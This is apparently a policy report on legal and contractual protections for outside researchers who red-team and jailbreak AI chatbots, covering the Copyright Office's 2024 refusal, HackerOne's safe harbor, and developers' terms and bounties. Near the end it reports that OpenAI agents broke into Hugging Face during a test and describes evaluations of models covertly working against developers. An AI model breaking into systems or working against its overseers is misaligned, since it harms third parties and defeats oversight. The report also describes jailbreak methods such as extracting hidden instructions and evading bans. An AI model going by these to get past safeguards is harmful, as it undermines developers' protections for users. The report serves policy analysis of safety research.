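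Two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office that good-faith research into bias and other harmful outputs could play a "similar, critical, role" to computer security research. Senator Mark Warner wrote in support in May. Klyman and colleagues counted both letters as endorsements of the exemption, but the Copyright Office described them only as stressing the value of the research.

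The Justice Department's letter makes a prosecution for testing a chatbot's biases look less likely, because federal prosecutors must consult the section that wrote it before they bring charges under the CFAA. However, the letter did not extend the department's 2022 policy beyond security research.

The Register also has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. NTIA supported an exemption in its letter of 24 September, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). It proposed to protect good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs in an AI system", under conditions adapted from the exemption for security research. The testing would have to avoid harm to the public, and researchers would have to use the results primarily to make the system more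 trustworthy.

The Hacking Policy Council's draft would have protected researchers only if they worked on a device they had lawfully acquired or on a system whose owner or operator had authorized the work. A researcher testing ChatGPT against OpenAI's wishes would not have qualified, and one with OpenAI's authorization would not have needed an exemption. NTIA removed this condition but stated in its text that researchers could still be liable under other laws, including the CFAA.

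### Why the Copyright Office refused

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, recommended on 18 October 2024 that the Librarian deny the petition. The Library of Congress accepted her recommendation, as Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reported, and left the exemption out of the final rule. The rule took effect on 28 October, according to the law firm Finnegan.

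Perlmutter accepted much of the researchers' case. She called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright. She also believed that if it did involve copying, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favor the researchers.

She narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that run on a company's servers, since nearly all the evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. The supporters had not shown that section 1201 hindered research on models that people can download. On this point she quoted the campaign's paper, in which Longpre and colleagues explained that outside testers concentrated on Meta's models because nobody could close the testers' accounts.

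She refused the exemption for the remaining systems because the researchers did not seem to be circumventing access controls at all. They had described three kinds of barrier.

The first was the account. Perlmutter agreed that a password or an API key controls access, but most federal district courts that had considered the question had held that entering valid credentials, even without permission to use them, is not circumvention. A banned researcher who opens a second account therefore probably does not violate section 1201. Breaking into the login system might, but nobody in the case had proposed that.

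The second was the rate limit. Perlmutter found that a rate limit does not control access in the statute's sense, because users only have to avoid sending too many requests and do not have to supply anything to get in. One of the researchers' methods was to wait longer after each error message. She considered this closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and noted that OpenAI's documentation teaches users how to do it.

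The third was the safeguards that stop a chatbot from answering. Some are separate filters that check prompts and answers, some are hidden instructions that the developer adds to a user's prompt, and some result from training the model to avoid objectionable text. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, none of these works like a lock, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through without a key. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but there was no evidence that the system processes it differently from any other prompt.

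NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but not entirely about jailbreaks. It argued that a researcher circumvents an access control if she uses a jailbreak prompt to obtain hidden instructions that the developer has trained the model not to reveal. This is a stronger example than a request for hate speech, because the instructions already exist as text the developer is withholding. Perlmutter did not think the evidence supported even this exception.

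### The evidence of a chilling effect

Supporters also had to show that section 1201 was deterring research. The Hacking Policy Council cited *Masterkey*, a study that tested jailbreaks on several chatbots. The study left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that account controls limit research. But *Masterkey* did not say that its researchers would have evaded the controls if section 1201 had allowed it.

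Perlmutter reached a similar conclusion about Reid Southen, who had finished his project despite Midjourney's bans. There was no evidence that the company had threatened him with a claim under section 1201. She also objected that Longpre and colleagues cited no source for saying that such bans cost hundreds of dollars and did not compare that cost with a typical research budget.

The campaign's paper did not help much on the legal question either. Perlmutter dismissed all three signs of legal risk that Longpre and colleagues had offered, because the security researchers who had won an exemption did different work, OpenAI's accusation of hacking was not clearly linked to section 1201, and a petition cannot be evidence for itself. The petition's supporters had argued in a circle by citing the paper, which itself cited Weiss's petition as a sign of legal risk.

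She also listed several studies that had tested ChatGPT, Claude and other closed systems without apparent trouble. In their June memo, Klyman and colleagues had already answered this sort of objection. They said that much of the published research came from groups with direct connections to the companies, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers might be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, since a list of completed studies leaves out the ones that nobody dared to start, but the memo has no count of either group.

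The campaign probably hurt its case by withholding most details of the suspensions. The U.S. Copyright Office wanted at least one concrete case of research that someone had dropped because of section 1201, though it did not insist on examples of lawsuits or threats. NTIA was satisfied with the academics' general statements. It also argued that section 1201 still mattered despite the companies' terms, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating the statute.

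Perlmutter was concerned that granting an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar conduct outside it was illegal, when it probably wasn't. This concern was reasonable, since an exemption for "trustworthiness research" might have made it seem that an ordinary user who rewords a refused question is breaking the law.

### What the refusal meant for researchers

The Office's reasons support the campaign's main complaint. Perlmutter concluded that "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" restricted the research. To argue that an exemption would not help, she quoted a warning from Longpre and colleagues that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions". They had written it to explain why developers should also offer a technical safe harbor.

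The same reasons weaken the campaign's claims about section 1201. If the Office is right, the DMCA clause in the proposed legal safe harbor would have developers give up a claim they were unlikely to win anyway, and the waiver of the terms of service matters much more.

A researcher who rewords her questions until a chatbot gives self-harm advice now has slightly more legal protection than before. If a developer sued her under section 1201, she could cite Perlmutter's official analysis that jailbreak prompts are unlikely to count as circumvention. That analysis would not settle the case, because Perlmutter was judging a limited record for a rulemaking and courts can read the statute differently. Perlmutter also stressed that she was not approving of researchers who open new accounts to break a platform's terms.

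As a fallback, NTIA had asked the Office to interpret the existing exemption for security research as covering at least some research on bias and other harmful outputs, arguing that such outputs may themselves be security flaws. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally requested an expansion. The security exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization, so it would not have helped most people who test closed chatbots.

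She had "significant reservations" about dropping that requirement. Earlier exemptions mostly concerned devices and works that people had lawfully obtained, whereas here researchers would use someone else's servers without permission. Running a large model is expensive, and she thought heavy unauthorized use might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services. The academics' proposal did not address that cost.

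Officials presented the refusal as a technical decision. In Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Wilson, an Office official, said the decision was not a statement about "the underlying policy around the proposed research". Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to try again in the next cycle if they could show that section 1201 was affecting them.

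That cycle is under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office's summary identifies only repair exemptions, so it is unclear whether any of the classes concerns AI research. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first comments and evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. If nobody petitioned for AI research by August, the next regular opportunity is about three years away.

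The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. The exemption for security research will therefore probably continue until October 2030.

### The requests to Congress

On 28 June 2024, while the copyright case was open, Klyman and colleagues published their memo with the Federation of American Scientists. They acknowledged that an exemption from section 1201 would not be enough, because researchers could still be liable under the CFAA and other laws. They addressed their two recommendations to Congress because it could deal with all these laws at once.

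The first proposal concerned the Defense Department. Congress had already ordered the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to develop a bug bounty for the large AI models the department was adopting, but only for security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors". The officer would have 180 days to expand the program, if Congress provided the money. The Secretary of Defense would also ensure, "as may be appropriate", that contracts with suppliers allowed participation in the bounty.

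The draft would have given some testers a reward and probably the supplier's permission, but it would have done little to meet the campaign's main demands. It contains no promise that testers won't be sued or suspended, and it covers only models that the department is integrating into its work. Someone who tested the public version of the same chatbot at home might get no protection.

The second recommendation was closer to what the open letter asked for. Section 9 of the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have created a safe harbor for research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues thought this safe harbor probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API and Microsoft Azure, and asked Congress to include one for generative AI in this bill and others. They drafted no text for it, so Congress would have had to decide who qualified, whether the law overrode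 a company's terms of service, and whether it prevented account suspensions.

They also wanted Congress to require companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI to share data about their AI systems with researchers. The open letter had asked companies to give researchers fairer access, but it had not asked for a law requiring them to share data.

The memo gives other agencies only a small part, in its answers to frequently asked questions:

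- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting guidance on red teaming, which could include protections for independent researchers.
- The Federal Trade Commission had jurisdiction over competition and consumer protection, and both affect researchers' access. The authors did not say what it should do.
- The National Science Foundation ran the NAIRR pilot, through which companies could provide computing credits to more researchers.

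Klyman and two colleagues made a bolder case to Congress than they had made to companies. They emphasized national security and argued that foreign adversaries would find the flaws even if Americans didn't look for them. They also wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". In the campaign's paper, they and their co-authors had conceded that the trade-off with misuse needed empirical study. The paper's position is more convincing, because a published jailbreak can help people who would not have found it themselves.

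### Federal statements on outside testing

Some federal documents of 2023 and 2024 encouraged outside testing but gave the testers no legal protection. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to write guidelines that would enable developers "to conduct AI red-teaming tests". The instruction was binding on NIST, but it concerned developers' own tests. The order also cannot have been a response to the open letter, which came out more than four months later.

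NTIA went further in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024. It wrote that the "creation of safe harbors from liability is relevant to AI accountability", whether they protect an AI company or an independent researcher. It also saw a role for government in helping researchers and other independent evaluators get access to the components of AI systems. The report set out policy views and did not stop companies from suing or suspending anyone. The campaign probably had little influence on the report, which appeared in the same month as the open letter. In its letter in the copyright case, however, NTIA relied on evidence from the campaign's organizers when it supported the exemption.

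The Defense Department had already begun to reward outsiders for finding problems other than security flaws. In January 2024, five months before the memo, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office launched a bounty for finding bias in large language models. This was a precedent for the expansion that Klyman and colleagues wanted, although a bounty protects only people who take part in it and follow its rules.

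## Later model wording for research protections, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, five months after the Copyright Office refused the exemption, the campaign's lead author, Shayne Longpre, and 33 co-authors published a broader proposal to developers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper again asked for legal protection and also set out how researchers should report flaws and how developers should handle the reports. In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt by changing a setting.

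### Why the researchers added reporting

The paper's 34 authors came from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. Their work built on a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. HackerOne argued at the workshop that the security field's methods for managing vulnerabilities could work for AI, according to *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Ilona Cohen and Dane Sherrets of HackerOne. The company also had staff among the paper's authors.

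In 2024, the campaign had said that researchers kept findings to themselves mainly because they feared punishment. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, their summary of the new paper, Longpre and Appel added that researchers also did not know what to report, when, or to whom, and that many companies offered only an email address. Many therefore reported nothing, or told only one developer about a flaw that several developers' systems shared. Others posted their methods on social media. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

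Adding reporting also made the proposal easier for companies to accept. A developer that promises not to sue gives up a legal claim, and the 2024 proposal offered little in return except goodwill and whatever outsiders chose to send. Under the new proposal, the developer would get reports in a form its engineers could use.

### Legal language and duties in the 2025 paper

Longpre and Appel describe the central legal promise as a commitment by the company not to take legal action if there is no evidence that a researcher broke its rules of engagement. The 2024 draft protects a researcher who "complies" with the rules, so in a dispute she might have to prove that she did. The newer wording seems to put that burden on the developer. This would help a researcher who cannot prove, for example, that she kept no copy of a phone number the chatbot revealed. But the developer still writes the rules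 and holds the usage logs, and the summary does not specify who would weigh the evidence.

Longpre and Appel also single out two common bans in terms of service, on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection". The second can prohibit harmless research. For example, someone who compares a chatbot's career advice to men and women has to send thousands of inoffensive questions, usually with a script. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers publish a policy that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security, sets rules for testers, and exempts anyone who follows those rules from liability.

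The paper's checklist for researchers keeps the main duties from 2024: stay in scope, do not harm real users or systems, protect people's privacy, and give the developer a chance to reduce the risk before publishing. It adds a duty to report flaws on a standard form with the information needed to act on them. The paper also proposes that researchers be able to report anonymously and still answer questions while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. Anonymity could partly make up for the lack of a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts, because a developer can't suspend someone it can't identify. It would work less well on closed systems, because the form asks for timestamps and the steps that reproduce the flaw, and a developer could probably match those to an account in its logs.

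The form also asks for the system's name, a description of the flaw, the policies it violates, and tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. For unwanted output, the paper recommends adding statistics on how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. This suits research on bias much better than the 2024 draft's duty to report each vulnerability promptly. Developers would pay for some reports through "flaw bounties", which extend bug bounties beyond security. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports on to everyone affected, including companies that supply data or build on the same model. This would help a researcher who finds an attack that works on several companies' models, but it would not give the researcher permission to test all of them.

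The paper also recommended that governments require safe harbors, according to Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director at the Knight First Amendment Institute. The open letter had called only for voluntary steps. Another recommendation was for governments to favor AI systems open to third-party evaluation in their purchasing, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept outside testing even if no legislature acted.

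### HackerOne's safe harbor

HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. It had earlier urged the Justice Department to explain how the 2022 policy on good-faith security research applied to AI. Derek B. Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She thought industry had to do the groundwork itself without new guidance from the department.

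HackerOne defines the protected research as "accessing or using an AI system" to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Researchers must design the work to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer or more secure.

HackerOne's AI text uses the Justice Department's definition with a few changes, most of which help researchers. The phrase "unintended outcome" extends the definition to hate speech and biased advice. The department protects access only if it is "solely" for research. HackerOne's text drops that word, so a subscriber who happens to find a flaw while making pictures, or a journalist who also wants a story, has a better claim to protection.

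HackerOne's AI text could also exclude research that mainly helps people who don't use the tested system. It counts only benefits to that system and its users, while the department counts benefits to a whole class of machines or services and the people who use them. Reid Southen's discovery that Midjourney reproduced film frames mainly helped artists and studios, who may never use Midjourney, so a developer could argue that his work did not qualify.

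A company that adopts the text makes three promises:

- **Terms of service.** It exempts the research from any term or usage policy that might interfere with it, "on a limited basis". The 2024 draft limits its waiver to the research itself. HackerOne does not explain what its limit is.
- **Legal action.** It will not sue researchers or "report" them, even for bypassing technical protections. The promise not to report them fills a gap in the 2024 draft. On the other hand, that draft also rules out threats of legal action, and HackerOne's text does not.
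- **Claims by others.** If someone else sues, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith. It has to do so only if the researcher asks and it has the information.

The text calls the research "authorized" and refers generally to bypassing technological measures. Unlike the 2024 draft, it does not name the CFAA or the DMCA, so companies outside the United States can use it without rewriting it.

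The promises cover only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. Suppose an airline adopts the text for a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The airline's promises apply to a researcher who gets the chatbot to insult passengers, but she may have broken the model developer's usage policy, which the airline cannot waive.

The research must also be "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher may have no protection if the company closes its program after she finishes testing but before she reports. HackerOne advises customers that a safe harbor should not depend on terms accepted at the time of the report, and that companies may not remove it retroactively. But that guidance is worded for security research and is not part of the statement that companies adopt.

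Unlike the 2024 draft, HackerOne's text sets no waiting period before publication. If the researcher who tests a chatbot for self-harm advice published early to warn teenagers, she could therefore argue that she was trying to prevent harm. A company that adopts the text might still make her wait under its own disclosure policy, and it could close her account on the first day without breaking any of its three promises.

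### The three versions compared

The middle column of the table follows Longpre and Appel's summary of the 2025 paper's advice to developers. The summary is shorter than the paper, so the paper's full legal language may include points missing from the summary.

| | 2024 draft | 2025 advice to developers, as summarized | HackerOne, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope beyond security | Any behavior of the system, including output the usage policy forbids | Safety and trustworthiness flaws | Any potential flaw or "unintended outcome" |
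| Who judges good faith | Nobody named, but the paper says it should not be the developer alone | Nobody named; legal action requires evidence that the researcher broke the rules | Nobody named in the text |
| Waiver of terms | Yes, for the research only | An exception from liability for researchers who follow the rules | Yes, "on a limited basis" |
| Third-party claims | The developer makes the researcher's good faith known | Not mentioned | The same, on request and if the company has the information |
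| Account suspension | All reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts, and reinstatement after mistakes | Not mentioned | No promise |
| Appeal | A transparent appeal and review | Not mentioned | None |

HackerOne's text keeps most of the legal safe harbor, including the wide scope that separated the campaign's proposal from ordinary security policies. It omits the technical safe harbor entirely. It also lacks the promise Longpre and colleagues wanted from developers not to restrict research because it was against the developers' interests.

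HackerOne has not explained why it left out protection for accounts. One likely reason is that promising not to sue takes little work, whereas protecting accounts requires staff to check flagged users and hear appeals. HackerOne was also extending a form of safe harbor from computer security that deals with legal claims. The omission matters because every punishment in the campaign's evidence was a suspension, not a lawsuit. The exemption from terms of service helps somewhat, since a company that suspended a researcher for forbidden prompts would be enforcing a rule it had waived for her, but she would still have no procedure for getting her account back.

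HackerOne's guidance on who judges good faith is close to the campaign's position. HackerOne advises that an organization should not decide alone, and that the two sides should look to best practices and standards if they cannot agree. This too is advice about security research, and an adopter does not promise to follow it.

The campaign influenced HackerOne's text. According to the guidance, the text is aligned with several recommendations, including those in the 2025 paper and the 2024 memo to Congress by Klyman and colleagues. This is better evidence of influence than the similar wording, because the 2024 draft had borrowed from HackerOne's existing safe harbor for security research.

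### Who has adopted the texts

No large AI developer is known to have adopted either text. Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne that hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, endorsed the 2025 proposal and called safe harbor "the foundation of this effort". But its endorsement does not bind the companies whose bounties it runs.

HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced its text. Companies that adopt it can display a badge on their HackerOne pages. Derek Johnson asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, and neither responded before he published.

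Anthropic has the clearest record of any developer because it uses HackerOne. The AI safe harbor field is empty in HackerOne's entry for the bug bounty policy that Anthropic published on 7 May 2026. The policy still excludes jailbreaks and still lets Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says the company's separate bounty for universal jailbreaks also runs through HackerOne, but it is unclear whether that bounty carries the AI safe harbor.

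Anthropic (2026) closed the disclosure program the same day. A badge on HackerOne listed the program as protected by the company's older safe harbor for security research. The program's own rules offered weaker protection than the badge suggested, because Anthropic limited its promise not to sue to people who had acted in good faith "in our sole determination".

According to HackerOne's guidance, adopting the AI text also doesn't change a program's scope. A company could therefore advertise support for AI research while keeping its chatbot outside the program.

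Companies will probably be slow to adopt the AI text. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found HackerOne's 2022 security safe harbor on only 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent, although HackerOne describes it as widely adopted. The figure is only a rough guide, because pwnkit makes an automated hacking tool, did not publish its data, and dated the audit five days before an event it describes. HackerOne turns the security text on by default for new programs, but companies have to choose the AI text. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off, which makes it harder for a company to drop the promise quietly after an embarrassing report.

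pwnkit also searched the programs' policies for rules on automated tools. It classified 131 programs as banning them and only two as clearly allowing them. Companies presumably wrote most of these rules with security scanners in mind, but a ban could also catch a script that sends a chatbot thousands of questions. HackerOne's text waives terms of service and usage policies, and it does not mention the rules of the bounty program itself.

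The 2025 paper's proposal to pay for reports of flaws beyond security has made more progress. OpenAI, for example, opened a bounty for safety and abuse risks in March 2026, though nothing links it to the paper. This bounty, too, excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

### HackerOne's interests and critics

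HackerOne sells AI red teaming and runs bounties for the companies it asks to adopt its text. Its announcement names Anthropic as a customer. HackerOne benefits from more testing and from a text that customers' lawyers will accept. The need for their acceptance may help explain why the limit on the waiver is vague and why the text promises nothing about accounts. But HackerOne also depends on researchers, who can take their work elsewhere. In its guidance, it warns companies that researchers may prefer programs with a safe harbor badge.

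Rob Enderle, an industry analyst, welcomed the framework in an interview with MSSP Alert. He argued that older safe harbors treat a vulnerability as either present or absent, while a flaw in an AI system may be an unintended bias. Public criticism of the wording by researchers or lawyers is hard to find.

Researchers criticized HackerOne itself a month after the announcement. The company had advertised AI agents trained on a proprietary store of exploit knowledge from years of testing, and Xakep's *ИБ-специалисты заподозрили, что HackerOne использует их отчеты для обучения ИИ* (2026) described some bounty hunters' suspicions that this store included their reports. Kara Sprague, the chief executive, denied that HackerOne trained generative models on researchers' reports or customers' confidential data, and the company announced an update to its terms. The dispute could affect who uses the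 safe harbor, even though it was about training data. The text protects only research that someone has reported to the adopter's program, so a researcher who distrusts HackerOne may have to choose between withholding her findings and being protected.

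## What outside researchers are promised in late 2026

OpenAI, the only developer known to have changed a policy because of the campaign, now forbids much of the testing that the campaign wanted to protect. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI does not define the first phrase, which could also mean using ChatGPT to test other people's systems without asking them. The second phrase clearly covers a researcher who rewords questions until ChatGPT gives self-harm advice.

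### OpenAI's ban and its safe harbor

The ban on unsolicited testing dates back to at least 29 October 2025, when OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) took effect. An earlier version, available as an undated copy on WiredWhite's website, barred users from circumventing OpenAI's safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work or the work was "related to research conducted in accordance with our Sharing & Publication Policy".

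The exception was never a clear permission. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its models' weaknesses and asks for immediate reports of safety problems, but sets no rules about jailbreaks. It also warns that it may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse. Still, a researcher could have cited the exception if OpenAI closed her account. The exception is missing from the current usage policy, and OpenAI's list of changes does not mention its removal.

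An outside researcher's best protection now is the safe harbor in OpenAI's bug bounty rules, which still covered "model issues research" in a copy from November 2025. The rules override any conflicting agreement, but OpenAI could argue that its usage policy doesn't conflict with them, because a company can forbid a test and still promise not to sue over it. The rules also tell researchers to follow OpenAI's other agreements. The promise should protect the researcher in a lawsuit either way, but if OpenAI's argument is right, the company could still suspend her.

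OpenAI may have changed the bounty rules since then. In March 2026 the company started a second bounty, for safety and abuse risks. SecurityWeek reported that the new bounty followed the same rules as the first, with several additions. OpenAI's own page on vulnerability disclosure contains no safe harbor and refers readers to the bounty, so the promise seems to appear only on one page of Bugcrowd's site.

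Under the second bounty, OpenAI accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions and bans, so it may pay someone to show how a banned user could return. But a researcher OpenAI has banned for a jailbreak would probably break the rules again if she used such a method herself.

### What the other developers allow

Other companies' terms are not much more permissive. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five companies prohibited platform abuse, and their rules often banned breaching guardrails or getting around a suspension. Davidson and colleagues concluded that research on how easily guardrails fail "would be prohibited despite its importance". They did not study enforcement, so their comparison cannot show how often anyone is punished for such research.

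Davidson and colleagues also found rules that affect researchers who don't study jailbreaks. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing off a chatbot as a human, which some psychology experiments require. OpenAI requires prior approval for national security uses, but Davidson's team found no link for requesting it.

The same test can break one company's terms and not another's. In November 2025, xAI was the only one of the five companies without a specific ban on harmful content such as bullying or suicide material. Someone who tested its chatbot, Grok, for self-harm advice might therefore have broken the terms only if she got past a safeguard. She would still have had to guess how xAI interpreted its other rules, so the lack of a specific ban gave her little security.

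Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, which would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under "appropriate ethical oversight". This resembles the waiver of terms in the campaign's draft, except that it requires oversight. Unlike most university researchers, an artist such as Reid Southen has no ethics board to provide it.

Anthropic's legal promise still excludes adversarial testing of its models, and the company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. A registration rule in its security bounty might help with account suspensions. Participants must open accounts with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to every request, which presumably lets Anthropic tell them from attackers without reading a research plan or writing to a head of department. This registration is much simpler than the one the campaign sketched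 in 2024, and it does not depend on a university affiliation. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks, so a tester who registered this way would gain no protection for them.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounties too. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded prohibited or false content that users generate in their own sessions. A newer AI bounty also excludes prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a system) and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants such problems reported, but through the feedback button in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

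Google acknowledged in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that academics and bug hunters had consistently asked for a wider scope. It explained that the same prompt may not produce the same answer twice, so when its staff cannot reproduce a report, they cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the flaw appears once in a hundred attempts. Like OpenAI's argument about bounties, this is a reason not to pay for jailbreaks, but it does not justify punishing testers.

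The table covers the 2024 survey's main points about protection. "Not checked" means the developer may or may not have such a policy.

| Developer | Legal promise for tests of model behavior | Who judges good faith | Waiver of terms | Access program | Suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, as of November 2025 | Unclear | Bounty rules override conflicting agreements | Yes, up to $1,000 in credits | Appeal, but no promise of reasons in the usage policy |
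| Anthropic | No | Anthropic alone | None in its disclosure or bounty policy | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google | Unclear | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | For some attacks, as of early 2025 | Meta alone | Yes, as of May 2026 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Midjourney, Cohere, Microsoft, xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

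Midjourney's May 2026 terms still forbid trying to infringe copyright, so testing whether its image generator copies film frames remains risky. Cohere permitted stress testing at the time of the original survey, but it may have changed its policy since.

### Appeals at OpenAI

It is unclear how often developers suspended or threatened researchers in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* indirectly suggests that some researchers still think it happens, since it includes a question about how to regain an account that OpenAI seems to have banned over the user's research. OpenAI answers that it supports responsible safety research but that researchers remain bound by its usage policy. Anyone who believes a suspension "was done in error" can appeal through the help center.

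This appeal differs from the one the campaign wanted. Under the campaign's proposal, a researcher could admit breaking the usage policy and still get her account back by showing that she was doing good-faith research. OpenAI invites appeals only against mistakes. A researcher who deliberately got past a safeguard has done what the policy forbids, so it is hard to see what error she could point to. OpenAI also does not mention an independent reviewer or a deadline.

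Researchers who join the access program still risk suspension. When OpenAI reopened applications in February 2025, its list of research topics included how people could misuse its systems and which approaches to red teaming might help (OpenAI, 2025). On the same page, it told applicants that the usage policy still applied to them. OpenAI could therefore fund a study of jailbreaks and later suspend the account used for it. An approved applicant might argue that OpenAI had solicited her tests, but that would not help with the separate ban on circumventing safeguards.

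The program's grants are also small and slow to arrive. OpenAI gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year. It reviews applications every three months and expects to issue grants four to six weeks after each review, so someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research. Researchers who change institutions cannot take their credits with them and have to apply again.

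### Vetted testing in biology

Developers are more welcoming to jailbreakers they have chosen. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty on biological risks into a permanent private program. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement, then look for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biosafety tests. OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000.

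Anthropic has a similar scheme for the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It shares a set of harmful biological questions only with accepted participants and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers.

Vetting researchers is easier to defend for tests involving weapons than for almost any other kind. A successful test may produce instructions for making a weapon, and even the list of questions could help someone who wanted to make one. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to insult people carries no comparable risk.

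Researchers without an invitation do not have the developer's questions, so they cannot easily tell whether a jailbreak that works on their own mild examples would also work on the dangerous ones. Using more realistic prompts makes them look more like someone planning an attack. A rejected applicant who runs the tests anyway breaks OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards, and OpenAI may also suspect her of breaking its ban on weapons development. An accepted applicant gets permission and perhaps money, but the nondisclosure agreement may limit what she can publish.

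OpenAI's usage policy contains a similar principle. OpenAI may exempt "specific partners" from some of its bans after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exemption applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. OpenAI's example concerns national security and law enforcement, and it does not mention outside safety research.

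### Evaluators inside the companies

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR does not name Microsoft, Midjourney or Cohere among the signatories, and it reports no promise to people who test without an invitation.

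About two weeks before the accord, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that NPR called the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work and can observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

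Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it directly. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, the two companies also run a joint business group that promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked about the potential conflict, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it.

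Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though Anthropic would still choose the nonprofits.

OpenAI picked four organizations for the first phase of its own program. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

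- **Apollo Research** will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It gets some unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behavior.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
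- **Goodfire** will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it discovers.

OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The company was also under pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that summer, and California sued OpenAI the same week ITPro reported the agreements.

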